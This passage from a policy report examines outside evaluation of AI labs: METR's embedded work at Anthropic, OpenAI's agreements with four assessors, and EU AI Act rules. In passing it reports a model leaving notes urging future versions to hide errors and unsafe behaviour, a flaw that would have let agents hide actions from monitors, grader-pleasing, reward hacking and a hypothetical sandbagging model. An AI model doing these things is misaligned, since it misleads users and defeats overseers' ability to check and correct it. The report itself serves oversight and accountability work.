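Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and a process developed over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some unread. He still prefers the arrangement to nothing, and wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities. Other security specialists quoted there welcomed the access but didn't address how many evaluators there were.

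Small teams have found real problems, though Krell is right about coverage. In March 2026, METR reported that one employee had found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. The two-person review at OpenAI had a similar outcome. This fits Krell's experience that a pair of auditors will find genuine faults wherever they have time to look.

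A team of six can therefore produce strong evidence that something is wrong, but if it reports no problems in an area, that is only weak evidence that the area is safe. Readers can allow for this if METR lists what it did not examine. METR may be able to expand the team, since it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, but qualified evaluators are scarce.

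### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments for a year before the six started. Its first review, published in October 2025, covered a pilot report on sabotage risk. METR (2026) later received an unredacted version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the report as Anthropic released it in February and another of a revised version it received on 3 March. An appendix explained how the two reviews differed, so readers could see how changes in the report affected METR's opinion.

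The next review was less favourable. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on automated research and development, meaning AI that speeds up the creation of better AI. METR (2026) found in May that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in estimating how much AI helps them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

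That review also came late because Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier. METR noted that the report's claims applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they did not cover Mythos. A careful outside review can take long enough that the company has a stronger model by the time the review is published.

Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR took on the first two subjects and SecureBio took on the third. METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team.

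Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, and METR's best guess was that this was correct. METR based its judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the review as questioning the report's methods but affirming that the risk was low.

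The public version leaves out some examples that METR had seen. METR disclosed that these examples made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is more useful than only noting that material is missing, because readers know to lower their estimate of the monitoring. They can't tell by how much, because the examples might show either a few gaps that Anthropic could close in a week or a problem with the whole approach.

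### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

On 5 November METR published two more documents. One reviewed the August report's section on automated research. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, reported METR's own study, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power, unreleased models' benchmark scores and forecasts for future models, and let it interview staff.

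METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the estimate was based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

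METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's speed doubled, then without AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level.

The study is good evidence for the value of deep access, because each shallower source would have led to a different estimate. In informal polls, staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity does not translate directly into a company's speed. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times in the safety document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*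 (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders who saw only released models could reasonably have thought Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its usual pace. The scores of the internal models ruled that out.

METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed it up further. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study.

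### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the study. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material, according to its redaction summary, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible obstacles.

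METR's report included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR said that this table and other notes in the text accounted for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. METR acknowledged that the report was not transparent about its evidence, and that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

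Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, did not dispute this. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

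The second reason is serious, since a description of the methods that doubled Anthropic's pace would be valuable to every rival. But it is a reason not to publish the evidence, and another evaluator could still have seen it under a duty of confidentiality. Learning whether a second team interpreted the data the same way would have been especially useful here, because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

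The job talks between one of METR's evaluators and Anthropic also matter more because readers have to rely on METR's judgement. If the data were public, a sceptical reader could recalculate the estimate and largely ignore the talks.

METR still published unwelcome conclusions despite Anthropic's redactions. In a review released the same day, it compared the public and private versions of the August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The finding appeared two weeks before Anthropic's stock market debut and two months after Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

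According to McCandlish, the work behind the November study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so the study does not directly test the third-tier terms. The older agreement covered all non-public information, whereas the October terms limit redactions to narrow categories. Data on what is speeding up research do not obviously fit any of the categories listed in news reports. If METR's six staff reach a similar finding, Anthropic may have to either let them publish more of the evidence or interpret "model architecture" broadly enough to cover it, in which case METR could object in public.

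The study may also affect what Anthropic has to do under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to its models' capabilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read both the report and the policy, thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. But METR cannot decide this, because the policy is Anthropic's own. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood under the policy.

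## OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November 2026, a month after Anthropic published its three tiers, OpenAI named four outside groups that would send staff to work inside the company: the evaluators Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and the company Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for agreeing on scope, settling disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

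California sued OpenAI that week, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presented the assessments partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord. It promised the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, "based on what each evaluation needs". Each assessor got different terms.

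| Assessor | Question | Length and staff | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and would the safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training records, monitoring systems, approved employees | Two public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests miss? | Not reported | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Can publish findings |
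| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | One report; OpenAI can redact non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

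### Apollo's four claims

Apollo is looking for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms or those of its successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

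The assessment tests four claims in two stages:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each claim needs different evidence. For the first, Apollo gets results from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The results include the rewards and the available reasoning, so Apollo can check whether a model earned higher rewards when it concealed something. The third claim is the hardest to establish, because finding no subversion in the records means little unless they are nearly complete, and the first transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were not.

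Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes earlier joint work with OpenAI, including tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming. That experience gives Apollo a head start, but it may have to judge methods it helped test.

### What Apollo may publish

Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions it could not assess. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the main terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

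Similarly, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because it would make OpenAI look bad.

These terms are better for the public than the approval right in METR's contract for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they are hard to enforce. Most damaging findings about an unreleased model will rest on confidential evidence, so OpenAI will nearly always have a permitted reason to redact, whatever its motive. Apollo's right to describe the effect of a redaction therefore protects readers more than the ban on redacting for bad motives does.

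The rules on talking to employees are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees may discuss confidential matters with Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. They work on OpenAI's devices, and the two sides keep a record of formal conversations. Apollo cannot publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

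### When OpenAI declines to attest

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one of OpenAI's monitors was off for nine days while staff were using an unreleased model. This would be relevant to the third claim, because the model could have attempted subversion during those days without triggering an alert.

If OpenAI attests to the gap, Apollo can report it, subject to redactions. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can still look for the gap in the monitor's records. If it finds nine days without entries, it can publish that as its own finding without mentioning the engineer.

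The rule has the most effect when OpenAI declines to give an attestation and Apollo cannot see the records, perhaps because they concern a model or period outside the agreed scope. Apollo can then tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers might learn that Apollo could not determine whether models attempted subversion during part of the period, but presumably not that a monitor had been off, or for how long.

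Readers also could not tell why OpenAI had declined. The engineer might have been wrong or describing a different monitor, or the statement might have been true and embarrassing. If Apollo reported ten refusals on the same subject, readers could draw a firmer inference than from a single refusal.

Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because an employee can be mistaken or repeat a rumour, and a company should have a chance to correct a statement before an assessor publishes it. OpenAI could do that by disputing the statement openly, and Apollo could print both versions, but under the terms as Apollo describes them, OpenAI only has to decline.

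Asking for an attestation could also expose the source. Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and OpenAI could often work out who had told Apollo from the short list of authorised employees and the record of formal conversations. An engineer who foresees this may decide not to mention the monitor.

### METR's proposal and METR's agreement

METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It can query checkpoints, read transcripts from training and testing, see the monitoring records, and run experiments designed to bring out hidden behaviour.

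In October, METR had proposed a much larger project, a broad survey of misalignment that would help establish the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents. According to a passage quoted in Mother Jones, independent researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This access would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive".

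The two designs differ most in what METR could learn about causes. METR can query successive checkpoints to find out roughly when a model began to cheat, and the transcripts can show whether cheating earned a reward. To test whether a particular exercise caused the cheating, researchers would want to change the exercise and train a model again. That requires the training code and tools in METR's proposal, and OpenAI's description of METR's access includes neither. METR also cannot tell from one run whether a problem is common across OpenAI's models.

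The agreement is narrow, but it covers part of OpenAI's training, which METR could not examine in August because the terms of the Hugging Face investigation excluded it. The largest run is also a sensible place to start if longer reinforcement learning makes misbehaviour more likely. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what they think a grader wants over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progresses.

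METR's second assessment would look at OpenAI's monitoring. In an earlier review, in July and August, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI expects the new assessment to be broader than the earlier one, but OpenAI and METR had agreed on it only provisionally and had not settled its scope.

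METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also calls for an analysis of how much AI is accelerating a company's research, which neither assessment would cover. METR has done that analysis at Anthropic, but OpenAI's announcement includes no equivalent.

### Transluce and Goodfire

Transluce is assessing the tests that OpenAI uses after the main training stage to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read their raw chains of thought and examine OpenAI's safety case documents, which set out its argument that a model is safe enough.

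Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will disclose what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions.

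Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. It will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings, including evidence that the public will not see.

Transluce controls the text of its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed dangerous behaviour in such a model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the committee would learn of it but the public would not.

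OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models and examine how test results affect decisions to release them. Transluce acknowledges that the access in the pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, so it falls short of what the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter calls for.

Goodfire's agreement resembles a research partnership more than an assessment. Goodfire's researchers will use its interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal states, to monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers. Goodfire may have the deepest technical access of the four assessors, but the public can expect to learn less from its work than from that of the other three.

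Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts somewhat in its favour. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has invested in Goodfire.

### The gap from "employee-like access"

As soon as OpenAI announced the agreements, critics compared them with Sam Altman's promise in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Her comments appear in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story republished by Boise State Public Radio.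 Von Arx thinks conversations with employees matter because outsiders can learn from them what they have missed.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and, in many cases, approve the people on the team. Companies ordinarily vet outsiders who will handle trade secrets, and the grounds for vetting in Transluce's agreement are reasonable. It would be worrying if OpenAI used its approval power to exclude a critic, but no one has reported that it did.

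thezvi identifies a larger omission, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Finding out might require reading the messages in which staff discussed an exception to a rule, so the lack of Slack access and the narrow scopes reinforce each other. thezvi still welcomed the agreements, because the assessors are credible and no law had forced OpenAI to invite them.

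OpenAI says it wrote its protocols with the assessors' input to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the work. It told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, argued that the assessors have access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

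METR's arrangement at Anthropic weakens any argument that employee-like access is impractical, though starting small is a fair way to learn how to protect secrets, and much of Slack has nothing to do with safety. OpenAI chose to give four groups less access. More assessors can catch more kinds of problems, and having several makes OpenAI less dependent on any one of them.

### The dismissals in October

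OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, while it was still negotiating with assessors. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some of the sensitive information had allegedly gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI defended the dismissals on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Research leaders said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. They also described, without giving details, a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. The leaders denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns, and said the company would continue to forgive good-faith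 mistakes.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said the company told him verbally, without giving examples, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

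Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

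Outsiders cannot judge who is right, because OpenAI has not published its findings and the researchers say they received nothing in writing. Both accounts are consistent with a dispute over what staff may tell outside groups, but they conflict over whether these three shared more than OpenAI allowed. OpenAI has not said publicly what it allowed.

That uncertainty could discourage other employees even if the dismissals were justified. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. Wang thought the lesson for remaining staff was that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI disputed Balesni's description.

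The November terms partly address the problem by explicitly permitting employees on the approved list to talk to Apollo. They give less help to an employee who is not on the list and has noticed something managers would rather keep quiet, because that person would officially have to go through OpenAI to reach the assessors.

Korbak had also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign with METR, though for less than METR had proposed. Balesni later recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. He had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised employee-like access.

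### Apollo's complaint in December

The terms Apollo Research accepted fell short of its own standard for access. In September, its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators need "employee-equivalent access", because tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise earlier, during training or internal use. Apollo called the November pilot an ambitious first step.

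Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That part is reinforcement learning. Under this interpretation, Apollo could gather evidence for its first claim, about training incentives, but would have little basis for judging what models do during internal use.

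OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

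The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI meant the training run as a first stage and Apollo expected broader access from the start. The plan did have two stages, but OpenAI's November description of the first included selected public and unreleased models, monitoring systems and flagged behaviours, which sounds wider than a single run. Nightingale's researchers concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

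Transluce's agreement handles this kind of disagreement better because Transluce will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's answers. A similar record from Apollo would show readers whether OpenAI had refused something important or had not yet received the request.

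## The European Union's rules on external evaluation

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which outside evaluators to invite and how much to show them. In the European Union, where both companies operate, the European Commission can also demand access to their models under the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024. The Commission is the EU's executive and supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office.

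### The Act and the Code of Practice

The Act has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the frontier models. According to a European Commission explainer, developers must notify the Commission of these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The assessment must include model evaluations, though in principle the developer's own staff could perform them.

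The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into detailed steps. It specifies four risks that developers of models with systemic risk must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than other methods, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, however. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers that don't follow the Code must demonstrate compliance another way.

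By September 2026 the official list had 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, the one that covers external evaluation. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code holds back innovation and that Europe has chosen "the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). The signatories have a taskforce to help them apply the Code consistently. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, the taskforce has a regulator as its chair.

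### Required or only recommended?

Whether Europe requires outside evaluation depends on whether the developer has signed.

Signatories to the Code "will ensure" that qualified outsiders evaluate the model in addition to the company's own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies. This wording is a commitment, because the Code introduces its optional suggestions as examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also interprets it as a requirement.

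Meta has made no such promise. It still has to evaluate any model with systemic risk, and it could try to persuade the AI Office that internal tests are enough, but that would be hard. In *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the European Commission calls external evaluators a key element of assessing these risks and traces this to Article 55 of the Act. Developers outside the Code are therefore strongly expected to use external evaluators, though no rule explicitly requires it.

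### When a signatory must bring in outsiders

The commitment applies when a signatory carries out a full risk assessment. It must do this at least before placing a model on the EU market, and again if something seriously undermines its argument that the risks are acceptable. Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests that do not require external evaluators.

A model that a developer uses only internally may therefore never need an outside evaluation. OpenAI had not intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the Code probably did not require OpenAI to have outsiders test it beforehand.

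One exception to the external evaluation requirement applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The other applies when a developer could not find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it may still release the model.

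Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models, and adequate information security. If they need confidential information, they must agree to protect it. They must also be independent of the developer in finances, operations and management. The Code sets no threshold for when payment makes an evaluator dependent, though a fee that makes up 2 per cent of its income is presumably harmless and one that makes up 60 per cent presumably isn't.

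### Access, information and time

Signatories must give outside evaluators adequate access to the model. Where "appropriate", this includes activations, gradients, logits, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must also share information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results, again as appropriate. They have to provide enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that could artificially lower a score.

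The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks, so it is not a strict minimum. OpenAI is a signatory, and SecureBio got only four days with GPT-6 Astra, but this alone doesn't prove a breach. OpenAI might argue that SecureBio mostly ran existing tests, or that other evaluators had longer to cover the same risk. OpenAI must describe to the AI Office the access and resources it gave its evaluators, so officials could ask why the test was so short.

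Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and the model's answers without express permission. This protects private test questions, but it could make it harder for developers to watch for incidents like the one at UK AISI unless evaluators agree to the monitoring.

### What the AI Office and the public learn

Each signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. It must also explain why the signatory chose its outside evaluators, or why it used none. Evaluators can also tell the AI Office directly what access they received.

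The AI Office gets the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. An American developer might therefore have to leave out what it learned from CAISI's classified tests.

The developer must give the regulator any available reports from the external evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A strict non-disclosure agreement could keep a critical report from the regulator, which would then have only the developer's description of the results.

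The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the developer can remove commercially sensitive details. The Code is written as if evaluators control the publication of their own findings, but it gives those who test before release no explicit right to publish. The 30-business-day limit on delaying publication covers only researchers who test models after release.

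None of this amounts to an approval procedure, because the AI Office may first see the report on release day.

### Example: a model that is "similarly safe"

Suppose a signatory released model A in February, after outside evaluators had tested it for all four risks. In September it wants to release model B, which is cheaper to run, without outside testing.

The developer first checks that A can serve as a "safe reference model". A qualifies in part because it went through the full assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its report. The developer must also know A well, which is assumed under the Code for a company's own models, and have no other reason to doubt that A is safe.

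It then compares B with A for each risk. B must not create a materially different way for harm to occur. Its scores on quick, up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher than A's, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would foreseeably make B more dangerous. The results might look like this:

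| Risk | Model A's score | Model B's score | Other relevant difference | Outside evaluator needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | 61% | 60% | None known | Depends on the margin of error |
| Cyberattacks | 40% | 52% | None known | Yes |
| Loss of control | 30% | 30% | B does more of its reasoning without writing it down | Yes |
| Manipulation | 45% | 28% | None known | No |

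The biology result is the hardest to judge. B scored one point lower than A, but if each model answered only 100 questions, B could actually be up to about 12 points better because of chance (at 95 per cent confidence). With 1,000 questions, it could be up to about 3 points better. The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for such errors, so a careful developer would run the longer test or bring in an evaluator.

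The developer makes this decision itself. It has to justify the decision in its Model Report, but the AI Office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report it must send doesn't have to include the comparison with A. The AI Office might therefore not see the argument for skipping outside evaluation until three weeks after B went on sale.

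If B passed for every risk, the developer also wouldn't have to give independent researchers free access to B after release, update B's report every six months or publish a summary of it.

Suppose that in November researchers discover that A deliberately underperformed on its biology tests. A can then no longer serve as the reference. The developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped for B, including the outside evaluation. B could stay on sale until May without any outsider testing its biological abilities, although the developer would have to act sooner if it found the risks unacceptable. By May, the developer might have replaced B with a newer model.

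It is also unclear whether the Code would let B serve as the reference for a later model C. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and B skipped part of it, so on a stricter reading it could not. On a looser reading, a developer could release a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, without ever needing an outside evaluator.

### The AI Office's own evaluations

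The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, whether or not the developer signed the Code. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can do this to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for external evaluations. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code, access to the servers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

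No private evaluator can demand anything similar. METR's team at Anthropic has access close to an employee's, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. The regulation also goes beyond AL3, the deepest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels, because it covers the developer's infrastructure as well as the model.

A developer that obstructs an evaluation or ignores a formal request for information risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach, but only through a formal decision under published rules. American officials had no such rules when they forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

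The Commission must consider a potential expert's ties to developers, including shared staff or ownership and any contracts with the developer under evaluation or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. This goes further than the AEF-1 question about current employment. The regulation only requires the Commission to take these ties into account. Treating every such tie as disqualifying would exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, since METR, Apollo, Transluce and SecureBio have all worked with OpenAI within the past year.

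### First uses of the powers

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give external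 evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and it can fine the company for ignoring that one.

In October Virkkunen said the Commission had sent the safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. It had also sent them guidance on carrying out external evaluations. She stressed that evaluators need expertise and enough time, because the models have become harder to assess.

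The Commission has been more forceful in public since the summer's incidents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation of its own, so nobody yet knows how well its access powers work against a reluctant developer.

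### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

In June 2026 the AI Office invited experts to help define the qualifications and independence of the evaluators that developers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) did not cover the experts the Commission itself appoints, who fall under the July regulation.

At an online workshop on 15 July, the AI Office presented its proposal for a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 of the 20 selected organisations took part. Participants were mostly positive but raised concerns and asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office published its response on 21 October and described its views as provisional.

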